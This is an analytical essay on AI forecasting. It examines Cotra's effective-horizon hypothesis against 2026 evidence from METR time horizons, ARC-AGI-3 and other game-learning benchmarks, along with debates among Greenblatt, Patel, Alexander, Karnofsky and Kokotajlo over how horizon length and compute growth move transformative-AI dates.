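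OpenAI's figures from its own research work show the same unevenness. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two months later, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models.

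*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites such data as proof that METR's chart is badly misleading. It calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons on real research work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while METR-style estimates were 33 and 41 times longer. The gap is real, but Naam compared the companies' figures with time horizons he extrapolated from a general index of capabilities, not with METR's own measurements of those models. An 80% threshold also widens the gap when agents sometimes fail at easy tasks. The same OpenAI agents completed almost half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and length only moderately predicts which tasks they will fail.

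All this fits Cotra's definition of effective horizon length better than it fits the usual reading of METR's chart. By her definition, a software project that lasts for months can have a short horizon if each change can be tested within minutes. Choosing a research direction might take an afternoon, but it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that RL is hard to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Greenblatt's month-long projects therefore strongly suggest that length alone is no great obstacle, but they give little reason to think that models can do without slow feedback where no quick substitute exists.

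METR's November update is a first attempt to measure that kind of work. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of them good enough to use. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There are too few of these tasks to support a trend line. Still, Faisal reports that a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was now "borderline above the bar".

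## Whether models learn new skills without long-horizon training

The case for long-horizon training is that models may need it to become good at learning skills that training did not provide. Finishing a week of work does not demonstrate this ability, because an agent can do it using only skills it already had. Cotra had argued from evolution that a model might need training episodes of months or years to become a good enough learner. In 2022 she named two results she would accept as evidence of efficient learning. In one, which tests meta-learning, a model trains on several video games and then learns to play an unseen one decently within a few hours. In the other, which tests gradient descent itself, a model does well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person meets in a lifetime.

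Cotra did not count few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from two or three examples in its prompt, because people learn such patterns almost instantly. For example, a bilingual reader who sees two English sentences with French translations knows at once to translate a third, and a model that knows both languages has just as little to learn. She wanted to see a model use many rounds of back-and-forth to learn a skill it definitely lacked.

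Cotra also discounted EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. It learned how each game behaves, such as that the paddle moves left and right, and then chose its moves by searching through predicted outcomes. Cotra guessed that a person would work out the same facts in 15 to 60 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair, since EfficientZero started with random parameters and the person has spent years watching objects move. Her own test is fairer because it lets the model train on other games first.

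### Games without instructions

The closest match to the game test is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, in which the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognizable pictures, and tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only those that at least two of them finished.

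The score measures how much experience a player needs. For each level,

level score = (h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the median number among people who completed the level. A model that takes twice the median number of actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times the median scores 1%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer does not lower the score. The median is a fairly demanding standard because it leaves out people who gave up on the level.

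When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for the next two models, which could see what a single action did but misunderstood how the game worked. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in early July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 two weeks later and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. By November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models above 97%, and GPT-6.2 scored 100%.

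Better memory accounts for a lot of this. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. In a second setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on how much it reasoned, and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the second. The same two changes had tripled GPT-5.6's scores, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's perfect score also depended on the second setup.

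With its reasoning preserved, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could finish the games. Astra needed less experience than people did, but it cost more. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $340 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

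Companies may have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate millions of lookalike tasks, and reports that Gemini 3 used the color codes of an earlier ARC test when nobody had mentioned them. Such practice would weaken the scores as evidence of general intelligence, but it matters less here because Cotra's test allows training on other games. The length of the practice episodes matters more. The designers meant each game to take people about 20 minutes at most, and *VISTA* (2026) reports that the human testers had a hard limit of 30 minutes. Episodes of that length are near the boundary between Cotra's short and medium horizons, and far shorter than weeks or years.

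Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an open system that learns these games by trying a few actions at a time and recording which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. The underlying model is also open, and Frieder did not train it on the test games. The agent's best entry ran on one graphics card and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

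An agent can also write a simulation of the game. *Twin* (2026) reports that a leading model scored 7.8% when it played unfamiliar games directly and 61.1% inside an ordinary coding tool. It scored 93.3% when it wrote a program that imitated the game, checked the program against what happened in the game, and used it to plan moves. EfficientZero also learned a model of each game and searched through it, but it had to train a network to do so.

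### Longer and less tidy games

Short puzzles that wait for the player's next move suit language models unusually well. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, which takes people tens of hours. But FireRed came out in 2004 and has many guides online, so the model's training data probably included instructions for winning. A long commercial game released after the model's training would be a much better test.

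In early 2026, models were still poor at fast, varied games. *AI GameStore* (2026) tested them on 100 games, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a median score of 12.4 on a scale where the median person scored 100. The top models did no better on games that needed little coordination, so slow reactions were not the only problem. All these models predate the jump in ARC scores.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to the first half of Cotra's test in *Game2Player*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model to imitate the moves in recordings from 518 web games, so it had feedback at every step. The recordings lasted about 70 seconds on average. The model's average progress on tasks in 50 games it had not seen rose from 14.3% to 31.2%, so practice with quick feedback did carry over to new games. However, they did not give the model hours to improve at each new game, which is the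 second half of the test.

### How predicting text trains a learner

GPT-3 probably gained its few-shot ability from text prediction, because learning from the earlier parts of a long document helps a model predict the rest. For example, if a manual defines an invented command and uses it in a later section, a model that has picked up the definition will predict that section better. Gradient descent then strengthens whatever internal process improved the prediction. Researchers call this ability in-context learning, a form of meta-learning.

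For a document of T tokens, training minimizes

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

In text prediction, the loss on every token after the first depends on how well the model uses what it has already read. A document of 100,000 tokens takes about six subjective hours to read and gives the model 100,000 pieces of feedback. Cotra's best guess was that a data point in meta-learning would last about as long as a person takes to learn the skill, so six hours of learning would provide only one data point. Text prediction therefore offers a way around the main reason for expecting long horizons.

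When a model is trained to predict text, most tokens test grammar or general knowledge and provide little feedback on how well it learns new skills. Few documents describe someone learning a trade over months, so text prediction may not train a model to learn over such long periods.

### What agents remember between attempts

To find out how well agents learn from their own experience, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times, with no change to their parameters. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. These are some of the results, on a normalized scale:

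| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no memory of earlier attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, full record of earlier attempts | 60.9 | 48.2 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode, a coding tool | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, a coding tool | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.6 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
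| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |

Opus 5 did not improve without its memory, so the improvement in the other rows must come from what it retained. When run in a good coding tool, it outscored the average of the five best students. This is impressive because Li and colleagues chose those students for their high scores. Only the best student in each game reached a higher peak.

The agents often made mistakes because they didn't revise what they thought they knew. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one agent tried a single combination, failed, and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. Keeping the full record avoids this problem, and it worked better than any summarizing method for Kimi K3, though not for Opus 5. Students were also more willing to change strategy. After a worse attempt, the top three students set a new personal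 best on the next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

Some agents also learned which actions worked without learning why they worked. When Li and colleagues changed the characters and layouts between attempts but kept the rules the same, Claude Sonnet 5's gain per attempt fell from 4.9 to 2.2. Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5, so stronger models may have less of this weakness.

Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, reached a less favorable conclusion using three simple strategy games, including a small version of Othello. Beginners at Othello like to flip as many discs as possible, but with practice they learn that this often leaves them with few good moves later. The human participants steadily moved away from this greedy play. Agents designed to learn from experience made noisy gains that often disappeared.

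The two results are compatible if agents are better at learning rules than at developing judgment. The rules of Othello are known, but comparing positions is difficult. A hidden rule about lunches can be stated in one sentence, and an agent that has written it down can apply it every time. Li and colleagues saw a similar gap in a game about running a haunted inn, where an agent correctly stated which rooms were dangerous for which guests but then filled the safe rooms too early.

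### A lifetime of words

The language test has a clearer answer, because leading models use vastly more text than any person. Pretraining for the larger version of DeepSeek's V4 used about 25 trillion words. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words, which is 250,000 times less and about as many as a child hears by early adolescence. That year's winning entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words, but mainly on tests of grammar and basic comprehension, and after training on the same text many times. So a network can learn much of a language's structure from a human-sized amount of text, but that amount does not come close to giving it the knowledge and skills that people expect of GPT-6.

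### Learning on the job

Whether this matters for transformative AI depends on the kind of work AI would need to do. The case that models already learn well enough rests mainly on ARC Prize's comparison of models with people, and it is strong for rules that take minutes to discover. ARC Prize itself makes the narrower claim that Astra's result is meaningful progress, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

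In a 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument that poor learning will hold AI back. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to edit transcripts and choose clips, and found them mediocre at both. The main problem was that they never got better. A human editor becomes very good by noticing small things over six months, but the models retained nothing they had learned about his preferences after each session ended. Written instructions did not seem an adequate substitute to Patel, who compared them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

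Patel thought that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment, even with more data on each job. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as people do.

The results from 2026 weaken part of this argument. Agents now keep files and long histories, which greatly improve their performance in unfamiliar games. But the saxophone example is about skill that is hard to put into words, and Guo and colleagues found agents weak at something similar. Five or ten attempts at a text game are also little evidence about what happens over six months with an editor.

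By 2022, Cotra thought the first transformative models might not need to learn new skills efficiently. If AI only has to speed up AI research, developers can train it on that work directly. Code is plentiful, and a finished program contains more of the reasoning behind it than a biology paper does. Cotra still expected AI to learn efficiently eventually, but only after inefficiently trained coding models had greatly accelerated research.

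Ryan Greenblatt took a similar view in a reply to Patel's essay. He expected AI to automate AI research fully before it matched the best people at learning on the job. Developers could make up for inefficient learning by building many practice environments, using more compute and data, and applying what a model had learned across all its copies. He also thought something other than learning usually limited the AI agents of 2025. In software, they failed at tasks that took people three hours, which is too short for learning on the job to matter much.

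Greenblatt also argued from compute that models must either learn less than people from each experience or need more computation to learn as much. He put a human lifetime of brain activity at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and expected training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP soon, equivalent to more than 3,000 lifetimes. If models matched people on both counts, such a run should produce something vastly superhuman, and that had not happened. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are consistent with models needing more computation, at least for short puzzles, since Astra needed fewer actions than people but cost far more to run.

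*ARC-AGI-3* accepts part of this argument but is less optimistic about its consequences. It describes reasoning models as able to automate any field where they have enough background knowledge and exact feedback on their answers. Extending them to new fields takes data and money, so automation will spread first where it is profitable. This could be enough to transform the economy if AI research is one of those fields, but not if progress in research depends on problems that nobody has prepared training for.

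Even if Patel is right about the bottleneck, fixing it may not require training on episodes that last for months. One AI 2027 author, also replying to the essay, imagined developers retraining a model every week on data from its actual work, then every day, until a better method replaced this. Greenblatt thought people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, much as RL does. On that view, models need to judge their own work more reliably and learn more from each result, and both abilities were already improving. Poor learning on the job would support the long-horizon hypothesis only if these less demanding remedies failed and models improved after practicing learning over long periods. A direct test would be to give a model and a new employee the same job and feedback for six months and see whether the model was still improving after the first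 few weeks.

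## How much the assumption moved the forecasts

Cotra changed her forecast in August 2022, long before anyone could run such a test. Her median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2040, and she gave the nearer dates roughly twice the probability they had before:

| Transformative AI by | 2020 model | Cotra in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 15% |
| 2036 | 18% | 35% |
| 2050 | 47% | 60% |

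The 2020 figures for 2030 and 2050 come from Epoch AI, and the one for 2036 comes from *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. They are the model's output, which Cotra described as close to her own view at the time. She expected the new numbers to be volatile too.

### Why Cotra changed her mind

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first three all made short horizons more plausible. The most important was that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. If researchers were ten years from building an AI scientist, but first built AI that made their own field ten times faster, they would then be only about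 one year away. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and she thought AI research was unusually easy to learn from quick feedback.

Her second reason was that such a model might not have to learn new skills efficiently. She had expected it to need meta-learning, which had raised her estimate of the effective horizon length to a median of several subjective hours. She still doubted that models could be trained to meta-learn with little compute. She had seen little evidence that they could, and counted this as one of her successful predictions. Her argument for long horizons therefore mostly held, but it had much less effect on her forecast date.

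Third, she added an anchor for scaling up GPT to about the size of a brain. She expected developers to add some reinforcement learning, using far less data than pretraining. The short-horizon hypothesis had a midpoint of 32 subjective seconds, while a language model's horizon is about one second. With her central values, the formula gives 2 × 10³² FLOP for the 32-second horizon and 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for the one-second horizon. Her published short-horizon median, 10³¹ FLOP, was already close to the lower figure, so the change may have been small.

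The remaining reasons had little to do with the horizon. Cotra had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth her trends implied, correcting this brings the date forward by about two and a half years, while shortening the horizon from 32 seconds to one brings it forward by almost four. She also thought that profitable products would attract more investment and that AI would help with research, and her trend lines had included neither effect. She didn't publish a breakdown of the ten-year shift, so the horizon's share is unknown, but the order of her list suggests it was a good part.

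One reader doubted the lower bar. Large experiments need a lot of compute, so replacing every human researcher might not speed up AI research many times over. In that case, automating the research might not be transformative, and the need for efficient learning would matter again. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This is evidence for the feedback loop, but the speedup is well short of tenfold.

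### What later models did with the term

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model in which AI speeds up AI research before it can do every job. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE model took their compute requirement from biological anchors. Davidson's central requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, between Cotra's medians for medium and long horizons. Horizon length was no longer a separate parameter, so anyone who disagreed about it had to change the total compute requirement.

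Davidson estimated that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. This gap makes the horizon matter somewhat less, because if the easier fifth includes work with quick feedback, AI can start to speed up research long before a developer could afford to train it to do the rest.

The AI Futures Project stopped using the brain to set the compute requirement. Its model forecasts when an AI will be so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first, the group estimated the effective compute needed for this by extrapolating METR's time horizons. These have the advantage of being measured, but nobody knew how long a time horizon such an AI would need, and the group was not sure that any finite length was the right answer.

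In 2026 it therefore added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on the revenue of the leading AI company. It gives most weight to the first. In a simplified version, the speedup minus one grows exponentially:

speedup after t months = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u is the speedup today and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a twofold speedup, a doubling time of five months, and a twentyfold speedup when the AI could replace the programmers. The speedup minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. For revenue, the group observed a tenfold increase for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for each, and the group acknowledged that its members might have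 favored values that fit their existing views.

None of these methods has a term for feedback during training. They assume that developers will keep up about the usual pace, whatever training the next improvement requires. If replacing programmers required months-long episodes, the growth in speedup would slow, and the forecast would reflect this only after it had happened. One of the group's forecasters allows for a version of this problem by lengthening his own forecast, because data may be harder to obtain than the model assumes, particularly where developers cannot rely on synthetic data.

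### Alexander's verdict

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander concluded that the horizon had hardly mattered to Cotra's forecast. He argued that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same answer as the whole weighted collection. The forecast also covers about twelve orders of magnitude, so he considered the differences between horizons small compared with an error in a growth rate. He attributed the forecast's error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the actual rate turned out to be about 200%.

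Cotra had said she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimize directly for a system that nobody had built. Alexander reports that later research found that the rate varied by an order of magnitude between tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left to improve, and progress at the frontier was much faster.

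The point about canceling is right, but it depends on Cotra's weights. Someone certain of medium horizons and someone split evenly between short and long ones could arrive at similar medians, but they would still disagree about whether transformative AI was likely in the next ten years.

His comparison with algorithmic progress is easier to check. If algorithms become 3.0 times as efficient each year instead of 1.3 times, the forecast falls behind by a factor of 2.3 a year, or about 150 (2.2 orders of magnitude) after six years. So by 2026 the error in algorithmic progress was still smaller than the three orders of magnitude that separate one horizon hypothesis from the next. But this error compounds, reaching 3.6 orders of magnitude after ten years and more than seven after twenty, while an error in the horizon stays the same size.

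Alexander also leans on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which put newer figures into Davidson's model. He describes the resulting date of about 2030 as what the model gives with Epoch AI's growth rates. In fact Crox made two changes:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, not 2.5-fold | late 2034 |
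| Training requirement falls from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

(Crox's average over several scenarios was 2030.) Lowering the compute requirement moved the date more than raising the growth rate did. The reduction was 3.7 orders of magnitude, about the distance between two neighboring horizon hypotheses. Crox got it without rethinking the horizon, by guessing that the models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and applying Davidson's estimate of how much more compute the rest would take. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data. Still, his calculation is good evidence that the requirement mattered as well as growth rates. An error in the requirement as large as a wrong choice of horizon would have moved the date by about eight years.

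Growth rates can also move the forecast a long way. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's anchors but replaced her assumptions about chip prices, spending and algorithms with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. With the median inputs from superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments), the model gave a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Some of the tournament's inputs had already proved wrong by 2023. Cotra's version gave 47% by 2050, and her conservative and aggressive settings gave median dates of 2090 and 2040.

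### What a longer horizon costs in years

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the delay from a longer horizon is

years = log(increase in the requirement) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Growth per year | Ten times the horizon | A thousand times (one hypothesis to the next) | A million times (short to long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |
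| 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 5.4 years | 11 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.0 year | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth and that actual growth was 10.7-fold. Crox puts growth in Davidson's original model at 2.5-fold, which also matches Cotra's trends after 2025. At the two slower rates, choosing the wrong hypothesis puts the forecast off by five to eight years. At 10.7-fold, the error is about three years, which is less than the uncertainty in almost everything else. Alexander's verdict therefore fits the actual growth rate much better than it fits Cotra's model.

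Growth in her model was also not constant, because she capped spending and limited how much algorithms could improve. Her assumptions allow a rough estimate of when transformative AI would have become affordable under each horizon hypothesis alone. In 2025 the largest training run costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the run uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches the cap in about 2042, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. Better algorithms halve the computation required every three years for short horizons and every two years for medium and long ones. The total reduction is at most two orders of magnitude for short horizons, three for medium and four for long.

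| Hypothesis taken alone | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Requirement when affordable | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2036 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 10³⁴ FLOP | 2063 |

These dates use the medians and ignore the wide distributions around them, so they could easily be off by a few years. (Rohin Shah's version of the model gave 2041 for short horizons alone.) The uneven spacing is more informative than the dates. Going from short to medium horizons delays the forecast by eight years, but going from medium to long delays it by nineteen. By the 2040s, spending has hit its cap and algorithms have little room left to improve. Affordable compute then grows only as fast as chips get cheaper and the economy expands, about 1.36-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes more than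 seven years.

Cotra's assumptions about algorithmic progress had already narrowed the gap. In a passage Hadshar quotes, she reasoned that if transformative AI needs little compute, better algorithms have less room to reduce it. She therefore assumed more algorithmic progress where the requirement was high. The median compute requirements for short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart in 2020 and about four and a half apart in 2100. If she had assumed only as much improvement for long horizons as for short ones, the long-horizon date would have been roughly 15 to 20 years later.

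### Today's systems on the 2020 scale

GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Growth of 10.7-fold a year multiplies that by 1.5 million in six years, so the largest training runs of mid-2026 should have been equivalent to roughly 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is well below all three medians:

| Hypothesis | Median requirement | Multiple of the 2026 level | Reached if growth stays at 10.7-fold |
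|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20 | late 2027 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 60,000 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 200 million | 2034 |

With the newer estimate of 15-fold growth, the 2026 level would be about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a third of the short-horizon median.

The last column supports Alexander's view best, because its dates are only seven years apart instead of 27. But that narrow gap depends on growth that probably cannot last. Crox expected training compute to keep growing at the same pace only until about 2030, since the data centers for the following generation would cost each company hundreds of billions of dollars. If growth in effective compute fell to 2.5-fold a year in 2030, the short-horizon date would not change, the medium-horizon date would slip to 2033, and the long-horizon date would slip to about 2042. AI that automates research could prevent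 the slowdown, and the gaps would then shrink again.

Models now complete software tasks that take people a week, using less effective compute than even the short-horizon median. The higher estimates may well have been too high, but they were for transformative AI, and all three medians are consistent with a world in which AI has used 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP and has not yet doubled the rate of economic growth several times over. Transformative AI arriving at, say, 10³¹ FLOP would help distinguish between the hypotheses, because that is about what the short-horizon hypothesis predicts and would be very surprising under the long-horizon one.

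Forecasters can also count the same improvement twice. Suppose a developer learns to judge an agent's work after a minute instead of an hour. In Cotra's formula, H falls by a factor of 60, and so does the compute requirement. An economist measuring how much compute it takes to train that agent would call the same change a 60-fold improvement in algorithms. So "algorithms improved faster than Cotra assumed" and "the horizon was shorter than Cotra assumed" can describe the same event, which makes the two explanations Alexander contrasts less distinct than they appear. A forecaster who shortens the horizon and also counts the change as algorithmic progress will get a date that is too early.

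The measured rate of algorithmic progress probably contains little of this, however. As Crox explains, Epoch AI's figure of threefold a year comes from text and vision models that needed less and less compute to reach a fixed level of performance. Those models got quick feedback throughout. Nobody has measured how fast the compute needed to learn a months-long skill has fallen. It could have fallen faster where developers found good substitutes for slow feedback, or hardly at all where they didn't. The figure of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP is therefore more trustworthy for abilities that come from text prediction than for the ones that made Cotra consider long horizons.

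### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. By Alexander's account, he distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach that nobody could sensibly treat as a multiplier on existing ones. If he was right, even a perfect estimate of the horizon for gradient descent would be of little use, because transformative AI would learn in some other way. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, mentions that Yudkowsky offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

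Alexander judged that no such break had occurred by early 2026. He considered the reasoning models of 2024 interesting but too small a change to qualify. Yudkowsky did better on the date than on the method, but his case for early dates did not depend on a break. He argued that either existing methods would pay off quickly or someone would replace them first, and so far the first seems to be happening.

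Holden Karnofsky conceded much of this. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by blind trial and error on long tasks, which is how the forecasting model represents the problem. He used the forecasting model to put rough limits on the date. He reasoned that by 2060 a developer could afford about the largest training run one could imagine needing, with an AI model ten times the size of a brain and tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to attempt even once. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, and gave about a 50% chance that it would. He gave at least a 10% chance of arrival by 2036, but had little sympathy for estimates above 50%, partly because he could hardly see how there would be enough compute by then if long-horizon tasks turned out to be important.

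Used this way, the long-horizon hypothesis marks the far end of the range, even if nobody ever trains a model on year-long episodes. The rough long-horizon date of 2063 fits Karnofsky's reading well. That reading is much less useful for the near end, where a shorter horizon and faster progress both make the date earlier and the forecasting model sets no firm limit.

Kokotajlo thought AI would probably push events past a point of no return by 2036, and that a later date required several things to be true together. Every task that could bring this about would have to need long-horizon training. Models would have to fail to generalize from shorter tasks, and nobody could have a way to break the long tasks into pieces. It would also have to be true that no one finds a more data-efficient method, and that brain-sized networks that are superhuman at short tasks still don't speed up AI research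 much. Karnofsky replied that people could have listed as many possible routes to AI in 1970 or 1990, and those lists would have been poor grounds for expecting it within 15 years.

Kokotajlo's list fairly describes what the late dates depend on, but its items are not independent. If a skill needs slow feedback, models are also likely to generalize to it badly, and developers are likely to find it hard to divide. Multiplying the separate probabilities would therefore make the long-horizon case look weaker than it is.
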